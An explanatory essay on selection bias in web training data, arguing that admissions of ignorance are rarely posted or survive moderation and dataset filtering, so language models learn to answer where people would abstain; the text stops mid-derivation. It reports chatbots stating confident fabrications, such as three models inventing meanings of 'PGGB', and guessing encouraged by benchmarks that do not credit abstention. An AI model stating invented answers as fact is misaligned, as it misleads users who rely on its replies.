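# Selection bias in training data: why admissions of ignorance are rarely published online and what language models learn from their absence

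## The claim and the background it needs

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers train them on an enormous collection of text, much of it from the public web, and the finished model reproduces patterns in that text, including ones nobody meant to put there. One such pattern may be the rarity of admissions of ignorance, since people who know the answer to a question online sometimes post it, while people who don't mostly write nothing.

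Someone asks on a gardening forum why a fig tree drops its fruit in June. A thousand people read the question and ten reply. What can a program learn from the thread about the other 990?

The page shows almost nothing about what the 990 readers who didn't reply knew. Some had no idea. Others knew the answer but saw that the third reply had covered it, or couldn't be bothered to write. The page could hold the same ten replies whether all 990 were fig experts or none had ever seen a fig tree, so no training method can distinguish those two cases from the words on the page. A view counter, where a forum has one, records the number of readers but not what they knew.

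The ten people who reply to a question online are not a fair sample of the thousand who read it. Suppose 900 of the thousand don't know the answer. If ten readers were picked at random and required to reply, about nine would write an admission of ignorance, a statement that they don't know. A real thread is more likely to show ten answers, a few of them wrong, because people who are mistaken but sure of themselves post too. Statisticians call this distortion selection bias, which occurs when the chance of being recorded depends on the thing being measured. For example, a telephone poll about telephone ownership would show that everyone has a telephone, because only people with telephones can be polled.

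The claim about language models builds on this in two steps:

1. The web under-records ignorance. It holds far fewer admissions of ignorance than there were people who read a question and could not answer it.
2. A model that learns to continue web text therefore answers in places where a person would admit ignorance or stay silent.

Anyone could check the step about the web without training a model. The step about models also requires an account of how frequencies in text turn into behaviour, and it has to address a difference between readers and chatbots. A reader who can't answer a question can close the tab, and most do, but a chatbot has to produce a reply. Closing the tab is probably the most common human response of all, but it leaves no text for a model to learn from.

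### From a pile of text to a chatbot

The collection of text on which developers train a model is its corpus. A corpus might hold ten years of posts from the fig forum along with encyclopaedia articles, novels and program code. Training on it consists of next-word prediction: given "The capital of France is", the model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and the procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that "Paris" gets a larger share. (Strictly speaking the units are tokens, which are often fragments of words, but nothing here turns on that.) The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it:

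$$\hat{p}(w_1 w_2 \ldots w_n) = \prod_i \hat{p}(w_i \mid w_1 \ldots w_{i-1})$$

Training adjusts a model's settings to make the passages in the corpus as probable as possible. A model scores best when its probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Suppose 97 in every 100 questions of some kind are followed by an answer, and the wording doesn't indicate which ones. The best-scoring model then assigns a 97% probability to an answer coming next. This model has described the corpus correctly, which is all that training rewards. Whether the answer is true doesn't affect the score. OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) notes that the text has no true-or-false labels.

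Developers call this first and largest stage pretraining, and a model with no other training is a base model. A base model given a question continues the document, perhaps with an answer, perhaps with four more questions, as in a quiz. All later training is called post-training, and it uses chosen example conversations, people's ratings of replies, or attempts that receive a score. After post-training, the same model responds to "Recommend a book about figs" with a recommendation. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, follows the usual division, attributing broad knowledge and the text's errors and biases to pretraining, and the helpful, instruction-following manner to post-training. The two-step claim is fundamentally about base models, which hardly anyone outside the field uses. To explain what a chatbot does, the effect has to survive post-training,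 or post-training has to produce a similar effect.

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states as fact. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" and reported the answers in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude gave the name of an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none abstained. An abstention is a reply that admits not knowing the answer, such as "I don't know what PGGB stands for", or a refusal to answer for that reason.

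Chatbots do abstain, but how often varies widely. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that its gpt-5-thinking-mini gave no specific answer to 52% of the questions and its older o4-mini to 1%. The two models very likely share much of their pretraining text, so it's hard to attribute so large a gap to the corpus alone. Kalai and colleagues attribute guessing partly to tests that give an abstention no more credit than a wrong answer. If they are right, models might guess even after training on a corpus with many candid admissions of ignorance, so a chatbot's inventions are not, by themselves, evidence that such admissions are rare online.

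The last term is calibration, the agreement between the probability a model gives to its answers and how often they are right. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example that answers with a probability of 0.45 should be correct 45 times in 100. Kalai and colleagues use the older comparison with a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 30% of the days for which the forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain.

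A well-calibrated model can still hallucinate. Suppose someone asks a base model for the birthday of a person whose birthday appears nowhere in its corpus. With no pattern to go on, a calibrated model gives each date a probability of roughly 1/365. If the model has learned from its corpus that such questions nearly always get a date in reply, it gives "I don't know" very little probability. The program has to output something, so it picks a date at random and states it as flatly as it would state Einstein's birthday. That statement is false 364 times in 365, even though the model's probabilities were calibrated.

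### Lacking a fact, having a signal of the lack, and saying so

A student in a history exam knows she can't recall the year of a treaty, but she writes 1658 because a blank would get no marks. Nobody would say she is unaware of her own ignorance, yet people often say this of chatbots on no better evidence than a made-up answer. Three separate questions apply when a model is asked for a fact. Does the model lack the fact, so that it can't reliably produce the right answer? Does anything inside the model differ measurably when it lacks the fact? Does its reply include "I don't know" or something similar?

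*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) contains a neat set of tools for pulling these apart, in the form of three prompts that go with the same question:

- The direct prompt asks for the answer in keywords and nothing else, so a grader can see whether the model has the fact.
- The "meta" prompt asks whether the model knows the answer, and allows only "Yes" or "No".
- The remaining prompt asks for the answer but tells the model to return "I don't know" if it doesn't have one.

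As in the student's case, a model could get a question wrong under the direct prompt, answer "No" under the meta prompt, and still give a wrong answer when "I don't know" was an option. The "No" is also a verbal report, which can be mistaken or can depend on how people in the corpus tend to reply when asked if they know something. Researchers can measure an internal signal more directly by looking at the model's probabilities, or at the intermediate numbers it computes to produce them. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) looks at the probabilities and finds models that give lower ones to text about unfamiliar matters without using words of uncertainty any more often.

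As far as the argument goes, a shortage of admissions would explain only one of the three, the missing words. A model lacks somebody's birthday because the date is absent from the corpus or appears too rarely to be learned, and more posts admitting ignorance would not supply it. It's also hard to see why the shortage would remove an internal signal of uncertainty, since the spread of probability over 365 dates comes from the dates in the corpus and not from what people say about their ignorance. The shortage could plausibly leave the model without a customary way to express that signal in text. Even when no particular date has a high probability, the most likely next words are still the opening words of an answer.

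The distinction matters in practice because each failing needs a different fix. The obvious fix for a missing fact is more text or a search engine. If the model has a signal of whether it knows the answer but its words don't follow that signal, training examples that connect the two might be enough. If it has no usable signal, examples of "I don't know" can teach it only how often to use the phrase, and it will be about as likely to say it in response to a question it could have answered (over-refusal) as to one it couldn't.

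### The claim as people usually make it

The claim has circulated mostly in conversation. Its shortest version, which comes up regularly in online discussions of chatbots, is that people very seldom write down a question followed by "I don't know". A longer version adds that writers who lack an answer go and find one before they publish, so the finished text omits the period when they didn't know. This mechanism differs from that of the silent forum reader, who closes the tab without writing anything. Both would make admissions of ignorance rarer in the corpus, but if the delay were the only cause, the remaining text would at least come from people who had done the work of finding an answer.

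In December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT appeared, the computer scientist Andrew Ng made a related point in a letter to his readers, *When Models are Confident — and Wrong*. He observed that a lot of text on the internet has an authoritative style, "hopefully because the authors know what they're talking about", and argued that language models have learned to mimic this style and can keep it up while getting the facts completely wrong. This is not quite the same as the claim about silence, though people often treat it as such. Ng was writing about the wording of existing answers, whereas the forum example concerns replies that were never posted. If every answer on the web began "I'm only guessing, but", the authoritative style would be gone, yet there could still be hardly any admissions of ignorance. Ng also mentioned that ChatGPT occasionally said it couldn't answer a question, which he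 considered a great step beyond its predecessor, GPT-3.

Both versions are reasonable conjectures that most readers will find confirmed by their own habits, but neither comes with a measurement. Searching a corpus for the string "I don't know" would not settle the matter, because the phrase is very common and often appears in the questions ("I don't know why my fig drops its fruit"). A proper test would take a sample of questions, count the replies that admit ignorance, and compare that count with the number of readers who could not have answered. Those readers left no trace in the corpus, so someone would have to survey them.

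Ulmer and colleagues counted expressions of certainty and uncertainty in several kinds of text and found that the mix differs a lot from one kind to another. Among percentages, 100 is extraordinarily common in newspaper articles, where people in quotations say they are completely certain, and 50 is much more common in books and Reddit comments than in scientific preprints. They then compared the corpora with the replies of commercial chatbots and found that expressions that are frequent in the text tend to be frequent in the replies too. The rank correlation was between 0.33 and 0.53, where 1 means an identical order and 0 no relation. This is decent support for Ng's idea that models pick up a manner of speaking from text, though the researchers could not tell whether their corpora had been part of any chatbot's training data. We can learn little from the study about the silent 990, because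 a count of the hedges people wrote cannot include the admissions they didn't write.

Kalai and colleagues conclude that removing the errors from a corpus and including abstentions would not resolve most hallucinations. They call the idea that it would "a natural conjecture", and it is a strong form of the remedy that people who accept the claim tend to propose, which is to add the missing admissions to the training data. Their conclusion rests on a mathematical analysis in which the training data contain no errors and may contain many abstentions. The result doesn't bear on the claim itself. The web may well have too few admissions of ignorance, and the shortage may well push models towards answering, even if correcting it would leave many hallucinations in place.

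## Why people who do not know an answer seldom post

People are much more likely to admit that they don't know an answer when a question is addressed to them personally than when it is open to anybody. If a gardener asks a neighbour why the fig tree drops its fruit, the neighbour will say something, even if it's only "no idea", because turning away without a word would be rude and the gardener would notice. If the gardener asks on a forum, nobody owes a reply, and nobody notices when a reader who doesn't know the answer stays silent.

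### When somebody has to reply

The conversation analysts Stivers and Robinson (2006), in *A preference for progressivity in interaction*, collected about 260 questions from videos of American friends, families and doctors' appointments, all involving more than two people. The person the speaker had selected, by name or with a look, responded to 97% of the questions. That person answered about 85% and gave some other response to about 12%, most often a version of "I don't know" but sometimes a reply like "What?" or a question back to the speaker.

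Staying silent in a conversation doesn't get people out of answering a question. In one recorded phone call, a grandmother asks her granddaughter for a promise, hears nothing for two and a half seconds, says "Honey", and repeats the question until she gets a reply.

Even in conversation, people treat "I don't know" as worse than giving an answer. They say it late, after an "uh" or a "well", and tend to add an excuse. For example, a man who doesn't know whether the peas are good explains that he hasn't looked at them. Others try to avoid saying it at all. One person crosses the kitchen to inspect the French fries before he answers. Another, asked by a caller about the condition of a building, says that he hasn't inspected it but has driven past a few times and it doesn't look too bad. A transcript of that call would contain a tentative answer from someone who didn't really know.

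The bystanders in these recordings are more like forum readers. When the speaker asked someone else a question, they usually kept quiet, even when they evidently knew the answer, and if they did speak, they nearly always gave an answer. It wouldn't be a bystander's place to say that he doesn't know either.

 

The parallel with forums isn't exact, because bystanders at a table hold back partly out of deference to the person asked, and a forum question isn't addressed to one person. The numbers are also small, since 3% of 260 is about eight questions, although the researchers looked at examples outside the main collection.

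### Offering "don't know" as an answer

Survey researchers can keep a question the same and change only how easy it is to admit ignorance. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser did this in a series of experiments collected in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). Interviewers put the same question to two random groups. They explicitly offered one group "no opinion" or "don't know" as an answer, while people in the other had to volunteer it. The offer is usually said to have raised the share of such replies by around 20 percentage points. The best-known question was about the Agricultural Trade Act of 1978, a bill so obscure that almost nobody could have heard of it. Roughly three in ten people gave an opinion on it without the offer, and about one in ten did with it.

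Some people who choose "no opinion" in a survey apparently have an opinion and are saving themselves the work of reporting it, so offering the option can overstate ignorance. *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (2002), by Jon Krosnick and colleagues, reports nine experiments. People took the option more often late in an interview and when they were putting in little effort. Leaving the option out didn't make answers less consistent over time.

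These experiments mostly asked about attitudes, and a question about figs has a right answer, so the percentages don't carry over. But the same people admit ignorance at very different rates depending on the form of the question, so there is probably no natural rate that a corpus could match or miss. A typical forum thread lets people reply but has no "don't know" button.

### What a reader gains by saying nothing

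Writing a reply takes a minute or two whether or not it contains an answer. An answer may save the asker's fig crop, but hearing that one reader out of a thousand has no idea barely helps. A poster in *Amazon wanting me to answer customers questions*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, describes the resulting habit of answering when you happen to know and ignoring the question when you don't or when you're busy.

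Replies come disproportionately from experts because novices have nothing useful to post. Being busy or expecting someone else to reply also keeps people quiet, but these reasons needn't change the proportion of experts among those who reply, because they can deter experts as easily as novices.

An expert's admission of ignorance is an exception. The reply "I've bred figs for forty years and nobody has worked this out" is very useful because the gardener can then stop looking, but only if the gardener can tell that the writer really is a fig breeder.

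The last reason is reputation, which discourages admissions of ignorance in particular. According to Scientific American's *The Problem with Failing to Admit We Don’t Know*, officials and scientists can fear that people won't trust them if they concede the limits of their knowledge, which tempts them to exaggerate their confidence. The economist Steven Levitt has remarked that he had hardly ever heard anyone in a company answer "I don't know" in front of the boss when they might have been expected to know. Backus and Little (2018) quote him in the working-paper version of a mathematical model of this problem.

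### Why an expert would rather guess

In the published version of the model, *I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2020), a decision maker consults an expert. For example, the head of an environmental agency who must choose how strictly to regulate a chemical might ask an expert whether it harms people. The expert is either competent or incompetent, and knows which he is. The question may or may not be answerable from the existing research. A competent expert learns the truth whenever the question is answerable, while an incompetent one never does. An expert without an answer may therefore be incompetent, or he may be competent but facing an unanswerable question.

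The expert reports that the chemical is harmful, that it is harmless, or that he doesn't know. The decision maker then picks a level of regulation $a$ between 0 and 1. If $\omega$ is 1 for a harmful chemical and 0 for a harmless one, the value of her policy is

$$v(a,\omega) = 1 - (a-\omega)^2$$

Squaring the error makes extreme mistakes expensive, so a middling level is best when the truth is unknown. She would like to hear about the expert's ignorance, because a bluff pushes her towards an extreme that nobody's knowledge supports. Afterwards she may learn something more, and she forms a belief $\pi_g$, the probability that the expert is competent. His payoff is

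$$u_E = \pi_g + \gamma\, v(a,\omega)$$

where $\gamma$ measures how much he cares about the policy itself. An expert who cares enough about the policy will be honest whatever happens to his reputation. The harder case is the one where $\gamma$ is zero or tiny and he mainly wants to look competent.

Suppose that half of all experts are competent, half of all questions are answerable, and every expert is honest. The four possible pairings of expert and question are equally likely. Only a competent expert with an answerable question has an answer, so experts say "I don't know" in the other three pairings. The expert is competent in one of those three, so hearing "I don't know" lowers the decision maker's belief in his competence from 1/2 to 1/3.

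If she never learns anything more ($\gamma = 0$), an expert can claim knowledge without risk, so he stops reporting honestly and his reports carry no information.

Backus and Little show that waiting to see whether the chemical turns out to be harmful isn't enough to stop an expert from guessing. He will guess right half the time, and then the decision maker will be certain he is competent. When he guesses wrong, she can't conclude that he is incompetent, because a competent expert with an unanswerable question can guess no better than an incompetent one and has the same reasons to try. She learns only that he had no answer, so her belief that he is competent is 1/3, the same as if he had admitted it. Guessing is therefore worth at least $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac13 = \tfrac23$ to him, while admitting ignorance is worth 1/3.

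Checking whether a question was answerable does lead experts to admit ignorance. A competent expert without an answer knows that the question was unanswerable, so he can say "I don't know" and expect the check to excuse him, whereas a confident claim would expose him. An incompetent expert doesn't know what the check will show. If he admits ignorance and the question was answerable, the check shows that he is incompetent. If he bluffs, he passes for competent on an answerable question but gets caught on an unanswerable one. The table shows how strongly each expert can expect, on average, to be believed competent when all other experts are honest and half of them are competent.

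| What the decision maker learns later | Competent expert without an answer | Incompetent expert |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer (half of questions answerable) | admit 1/3, guess at least 2/3 | admit 1/3, guess at least 2/3 |
| Whether the question was answerable (half are) | admit 1/2, guess 0 | admit 1/4, guess 1/2 |
| Whether the question was answerable (a quarter are) | admit 1/2, guess 0 | admit 3/8, guess 1/4 |

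In the bottom row both experts do better by admitting, so full honesty can last. Writing $p_e$ for the share of answerable questions and $p_g$ for the share of competent experts, the general condition is

$$p_e \le \frac{p_g}{1+p_g}$$

which comes to 1/3 when half the experts are competent. (This also requires $\gamma$ to be slightly above zero, or a check on the answer as well. Otherwise an expert who knows that the chemical is harmful has no particular reason to say so.) Above that threshold incompetent experts start to bluff some of the time, and once more than two thirds of questions are answerable they always do. At that point "I don't know" comes only from competent people, which is rather a nice result, and roughly the opposite of what the boss in Levitt's story would assume.

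The argument against checking answers relies on a strict rule about beliefs. Backus and Little require experts with identical incentives to behave identically, and they don't let the decision maker treat a wrong guess as a special sign of incompetence. They report similar but less clean results under the looser standard rule. Real bosses may well punish a confident error more harshly than the strict rule allows, and if experts expect that, checking answers would deter some bluffing.

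A more basic difference between a forum and the agency is that the expert in the model has to send some message, while a forum reader can stay silent. Silence leaves a reader's reputation unchanged, because nobody knows that he saw the question. With the round numbers above, he keeps his 1/2, while an admission that nobody can check would lower it to 1/3. This explains why readers don't admit ignorance, but not why they don't guess. A bluff might raise a reader's standing, so readers who cared only about reputation would fill every thread with guesses. Presumably most don't care enough about the esteem of strangers to make the effort.

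If the model is right, written admissions of ignorance should also be easier to find among people who can tell an unanswerable question from an easy one. Backus and Little think the case in which experts admit they don't know fits specialists at the research frontier, at conferences and in academic journals.

### Null results

Journals also have a selection problem, however candid their authors are about open questions. Many researchers never publish null results, which come from studies that look for an effect and find none. *Publication bias in the social sciences* (2014), by Annie Franco, Neil Malhotra and Gabor Simonovits, followed 221 studies from a programme that had reviewed every proposal before the data were collected, so its list included studies that were never published. Strong results were about 40 percentage points more likely than null results to be published, and about 60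 points more likely to be written up. Much of the loss therefore happened before submission, when researchers decided that a paper wasn't worth writing. A null result is a finding and not an admission of ignorance, but the decision not to write it up resembles that of a forum reader who doesn't know an answer and leaves without posting. Forums, however, have no comparable list of the people who didn't post.

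### Amazon's e-mails to past buyers

For years Amazon let shoppers post questions on a product's page and e-mailed those questions to people who had bought the product. *STRANGE... Asked by Amazon to answer a customer question*, a merchant's complaint on Amazon's seller forum, gives the title of one such e-mail as "Can you answer this question about…". The e-mails made questions meant for anyone look as if they were addressed to the recipient, and some recipients dutifully replied that they didn't know.

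Shoppers found these replies baffling. One poster in *Amazon wanting me to answer customers questions* had received several useless answers to their own questions, and learned only from the thread that people felt they were supposed to respond. In another thread, *Why do people answer amazon product questions, "I don't know"?*, someone claims that Amazon's message included an "I don't know" option. If that's true, Amazon was repeating Schuman and Presser's experiment on its customers, but the claim rests on one anonymous person's word. A commenter on the blog post *My favorite kind of Amazon Q&A* suggested that Amazon tell people they needn't continue if they didn't know the answer.

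Roy, Balapanuru and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Generative Approach for Question Answering in E-Commerce*, counted phrases such as "I don't know", "I have no idea" and "I can't say" in part of the Amazon data that researchers use to train answer-writing programs. Such phrases appeared in 3.04% of the training answers about sports products (roughly 1,200 of 40,517) and 3.64% of those about home products. The count is a crude measure because an answer can include such a phrase and still be useful. In one reply, a customer can't comment on what a box is made of but warns that the top doesn't stay on tight.

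Three or four per cent is well below the 12% of non-answers in face-to-face talk. The two figures measure different things, but one would expect a gap in that direction, since a buyer can delete an e-mail and nobody will ask again. Most buyers probably did delete it. McAuley Lab's *Amazon question/answer data* lists 444,900 answers to 114,496 questions about sports and outdoor products, a little under four each, and popular products must have had far more buyers than that. Without a matching count from a shop that never e-mailed anyone, the e-mails are only a plausible cause of the admissions.

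Roy and colleagues also examined answers generated by programs trained on this data. The phrases appeared in 6.9% of those about sports products and 16.31% of those about home products, two to four times as often as in the customers' own answers. A likely reason is that real answers differ from product to product, while "I don't know" fits any question, so a program that selects the most likely wording will favour the stock phrase. These were small, specialised systems from 2020, and today's chatbots may behave quite differently. But the result shows that admissions can survive in the output even when they make up only a few per cent of the training text. Roy and colleagues saw the phrases as a defect because they gave customers no information, so they removed every question with such a reply from the data and retrained the programs.

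## How forum rules and dataset filters remove more admissions

If one of the 990 silent readers did reply to the question about the fig tree, he might write, "No idea, mine does it too." A language model can learn from this reply only if it is still online when somebody collects the page and then passes the collector's filters. Moderators, voters and dataset builders all have ordinary reasons for discarding such a reply.

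### Moderators and the "not an answer" flag

Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites on subjects from programming to gardening. Readers vote posts up or down, and a post's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. Full answers go below the question, and passing remarks go in the comments.

If the visitor posts his six-word fig reply as an answer on Stack Overflow, he breaks the rules. The help page *Why and how are some answers deleted?* lists the kinds of answer that users may remove. These include "Me too!" responses and posts that are "not even a partial answer", and his reply is arguably both.

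Other Stack Exchange users can flag an answer that only admits ignorance as "not an answer". The flag covers any answer that "does not attempt to answer the question", according to *What is the "not an answer" flag and what is its purpose?*, a post on Meta Stack Exchange, where users discuss how the network runs. One of the post's examples is a reply from a person who has the same problem and wants to know if anyone has found a solution. "I don't know" isn't among the examples, but a bare admission would fall under the catch-all for replies that don't address the question in any way.

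The flag normally sends the reply to other users for review. According to the deletion FAQ on Meta Stack Exchange, a reply with a score of zero or below is deleted once six reviewers recommend it, or four on Stack Overflow, the network's site for programmers. A single moderator can delete any post.

The rules are more lenient toward wrong answers. If the visitor had blamed the moon for the fallen figs, users should vote his reply down but leave it in place. In *The SE guidelines point towards that answer having been deleted incorrectly*, from RPG Meta Stack Exchange, which covers the site for role-playing games, a user defends this policy by arguing that a downvoted answer shows visitors what not to do. That makes sense for people who can see the score, but it also means that the rules protect a confident wrong answer and not an honest reply that leaves the question unanswered.

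Deletion hides a post from ordinary visitors and keeps it out of the data dumps, the copies of its contents that Stack Exchange releases for other people to use. Anyone who builds a dataset from the dumps can't tell from them that the post existed. A program that copied the page before reviewers deleted the post might still have it.

### When an expert doesn't know

r/AskHistorians, a history forum on the discussion site Reddit, is stricter still. Its front page warns that answers must be "in-depth and comprehensive, or they will be removed". Gilbert (2020), in *I run the world's largest historical outreach project*, a case study of the forum's moderation, treats it as a form of public scholarship. "No idea, mine does it too" would have no chance there, and neither would a correct answer of one line.

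Yet one of the forum's threads contains a blunt admission of ignorance. A question about why so many medieval paintings show people battling large snails received more than 5,000 upvotes. The reply that History News Network picked out as the most straightforward begins "We don't know. Seriously." Its writer adds that there are as many explanations as scholars, and that medieval people found the snails funny too.

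The historian is saying that nobody in her field knows the answer, while the fig grower is saying only that he doesn't. Stack Exchange's rules allow the same distinction, since a reply explaining why nobody has settled a question addresses that question. One thread about snails can't show how often such replies survive. But if the pattern is general, moderated forums give a model examples of "we don't know" in reply to questions that experts can't answer, and very few of "I don't know" in reply to questions that somebody else could. A model that lacks an obscure person's birthday is in the fig grower's position, because other people know the date.

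### Three upvotes

If the reviewers miss the fig reply, it stays up, but it still needs votes, because dataset builders use scores to pick out good answers without reading millions of them. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes a corpus of about 800 gigabytes assembled from 22 sources, including the Stack Exchange dumps. The corpus includes at most the top three answers from each thread, and only those with at least three upvotes. It keeps only the text of questions and answers, so the visitor's remark would presumably be missing as well if he had followed the rules and posted it as a comment.

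This threshold also removes correct answers, since plenty of them never collect three upvotes on a quiet gardening site. It lowers the proportion of admissions only if voters upvote them less often than answers. They probably do, since people mostly upvote what they find useful.

Fan, Jernite and colleagues (2019), in *ELI5*, used a similar rule to collect 272,000 questions from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Both the question and at least one of its answers needed a score of at least two. They used the highest-scoring answer as the reference against which to compare a program's output. In a random sample of 500 question-answer pairs, they judged that 94.5% of the reference answers fully addressed the question. At most about 27 of the 500 could therefore have been bare admissions of ignorance, and some of those were probably just incomplete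 or wrong.

According to a description of the dataset in *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (2021), the forum's rules require people to ask for objective explanations of well-established facts. On a forum that follows this rule, "nobody knows" would rarely be the right answer, so voters had few such replies to vote on.

Fan and colleagues also paid people to judge whether answers were correct. When they tried including an "I don't know" option, raters chose it only around 8% of the time. Without that option, raters who didn't know had to pick a side, so those ratings contain no admissions either.

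Votes still affect which replies people see in newer systems. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) audits Reddit Answers, a search product that finds Reddit comments relevant to a question and writes a reply from them. Reddit Answers isn't a training set, but the audit shows how software treats comments that people have already voted on. Comments with a score of zero or below made up 5.1% of those the researchers fetched but only 0.53% of those the system used. Among comments from the same thread, the system also favoured formal writing over personal experience. This preference was weaker but still present after the researchers controlled for votes and position.

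When Reddit Answers then rewrote the quoted comments into replies, first-person singular pronouns fell from 3.3% of the words to 0.06%, so an "I don't know" was unlikely to survive. But hedging words such as "maybe" rose slightly, from 4.0% to 4.7%, so the system was not simply making everything sound certain. The audit has no separate figures for admissions of ignorance, and one with many upvotes might still be quoted.

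### Questions that disappear with their threads

In the cases so far, a reply to the question about the fig tree might be removed, but the question remained. The whole thread can also be removed, and then the question is missing from the training data as well.

On Stack Exchange, deleting the visitor's reply may leave the question with no answers, and scripts automatically delete some unanswered questions. They can delete a question with a negative score after 30 days, and one with a score of zero after a year if it has averaged fewer than 1.5 views a day and has fewer than two comments. If the fig question had a score of zero, 400 views in its first year (about 1.1 a day) and one comment, the script would delete it, but a second comment, even "no idea", would prevent that.

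By Stack Overflow's own tally, around 30% of the questions on the site have no answer that anyone has upvoted or the asker has accepted. This figure doesn't measure how much programmers don't know, because some questions are too vague to answer and others concern a fault in one person's computer that nobody else can reproduce.

Dataset builders then remove more. Fan and colleagues dropped every question without a well-received answer. Gao and colleagues don't explain what happened to Stack Exchange questions when no answer reached three upvotes, but their Stack Exchange data contained 15.6 million documents from 365 sites at a time when Stack Overflow alone had roughly 20 million questions. Several million questions must have been left out, probably those with no qualifying answer. For Hacker News, a site where people discuss links, Gao and colleagues required at least one comment on each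 story.

The builders had a good reason to remove threads with unanswered questions, because a model can't learn how to answer from a question alone. But those threads also showed that some questions get no answer. Without them, the remaining text makes it seem that nearly everyone who asks a question gets a reply that other people approve of.

### Pages that resemble a textbook

Most web text in a corpus comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, rather than from forum dumps. Much of that archive is advertising, menus and spam, so developers train a classifier, a small program that scores each page, and keep the pages that score well.

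Reddit votes indirectly determined which pages The Pile's classifier treated as good. Gao and colleagues collected pages that Reddit users had linked to, removed any with a combined score under three, and called the result OpenWebText2. Biderman, Bicheno and Gao (2022) write in *Datasheet for the Pile* that it was modeled partly on WebText, which OpenAI assembled for GPT-2 in 2019 from links with at least three karma, Reddit's term for net upvotes. This threshold applies to the link, not to replies on the linked page, so a thread full of admissions of ignorance could be included if its link got enough upvotes.

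Gao and colleagues then trained their classifier to tell OpenWebText2 pages from the rest of Common Crawl. Following the developers of GPT-3, they kept a page with score $s$, between 0 and 1, whenever a random number exceeded $1-s$. With their settings, the chance of keeping a page works out at

$$P(\text{keep}) = \frac{1}{(2-s)^3}$$

This kind of filter removes many low-scoring pages but not all of them. It always keeps a page with a perfect score, keeps a page that scores 0.5 about 30% of the time, and keeps even the lowest-scoring page one time in eight. Overall, it kept about 24% of pages.

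FineWeb, a more recent public corpus, has firmer limits. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes removing every page on which at least 67% of lines had fewer than 30 characters. A thread made up mostly of replies like "No idea, mine does it too." (26 characters) would be removed, but so would a thread of equally short answers, such as "Too much water". The filters also removed pages where repeated lines made up at least 10% of the characters, so a page is more likely to be removed if several people post the same stock phrase word for word.

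FineWeb-Edu is a smaller corpus filtered from FineWeb. Its creators had a language model, Llama 3, score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching schoolchildren. They then trained a small classifier to imitate those scores and ran it on all of FineWeb. Keeping only pages that scored 3 or more cut 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. Developers still use FineWeb-Edu. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model trained partly on it and puts the amount removed at about 92%.

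The filter is popular because it raises scores on the tests that developers care about. Penedo and colleagues trained a model on each corpus and compared their scores. With FineWeb-Edu, the score rose from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) reprints the instructions Llama 3 received for scoring pages. A page earns points for covering school topics, for being coherent, and for resembling a textbook chapter with exercises and solutions. The instructions don't mention admitting ignorance, but a thread in which nobody knows the answer is unlikely to earn the points for resembling a textbook chapter.

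Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested how much style affects the classifier's scores by having another language model rewrite 100,000 pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep all the facts and add none. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6% of the pages moved from below the threshold to above it. One page was a chatty review that began by calling a cup of tea one of the most perfect the writer had ever had. The rewritten version said that "a user" had prepared the tea, and the score rose from 0.52 to 2.76, which rounds up to a passing score. The rewriting may have changed more than style, so these figures only approximate the effect of style. Even so, the result suggests that pages in the casual first person, where one would expect to find "I don't know", are at a disadvantage.

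Neither team measured what the filter does to admissions of ignorance. Penedo and colleagues looked at exam scores, topics, word associations and how well their models predicted different kinds of text. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu was worse than the FineWeb model at predicting Reddit and 4chan posts and better at predicting Wikipedia and academic papers, so the filter probably removes a lot of forum talk. That should reduce the number of admissions like the fig grower's. But researchers also write in academic papers that the cause of something is unknown, so the filter could raise the share of that kind of admission. It would be easy to test the effect directly by taking pages that contain an admission, replacing it with a confident answer of the same length and style, and checking whether the filter's score changes.

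### Text that nobody voted on

"I don't know" is common in speech, where these filters don't apply. In *From Corpus to Classroom* (2007), O'Keeffe, McCarthy and Carter found that it was the most frequent three-word sequence in five million words of recorded British and Irish speech, occurring roughly a thousand times per million words. Not all of these were admissions, since speakers often use the phrase to soften an opinion ("I don't know, I quite liked it"). We also can't compare this rate directly with the 3% that Roy and colleagues found on Amazon, which is a share of answers rather than words.

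Some speech-like text does reach models. The Pile includes film and television subtitles, emails from the energy company Enron, and sixteen years of chat logs from channels for Ubuntu operating system users. Gao and colleagues removed automatic notices from the chat logs, such as those announcing that somebody had joined, but kept what people typed. A line didn't need votes or a moderator's approval to stay in the corpus.

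These sources contain many questions that one person put to another, so a model trained on The Pile has probably seen many instances of "I don't know." In films, though, the questions are more likely to be about characters' lives, such as where somebody's brother went last night, than about facts, such as why figs drop in June. The questions in the Ubuntu logs are closer to what people ask a chatbot, but users usually post them to a whole channel, as they would on a forum.

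## A worked model of the selection

Three numbers are enough to work out how rare admissions of ignorance will be in a thread. Let $k$ be the share of readers who know the answer, $s_1$ the chance that a reader who knows it posts it, and $s_0$ the chance that a reader who doesn't know it posts an admission. With $N$ readers, the thread should collect about $Nks_1$ answers and $N(1-k)s_0$ admissions. Dividing the admissions by all the replies cancels $N$ and leaves the share of replies that admit ignorance:

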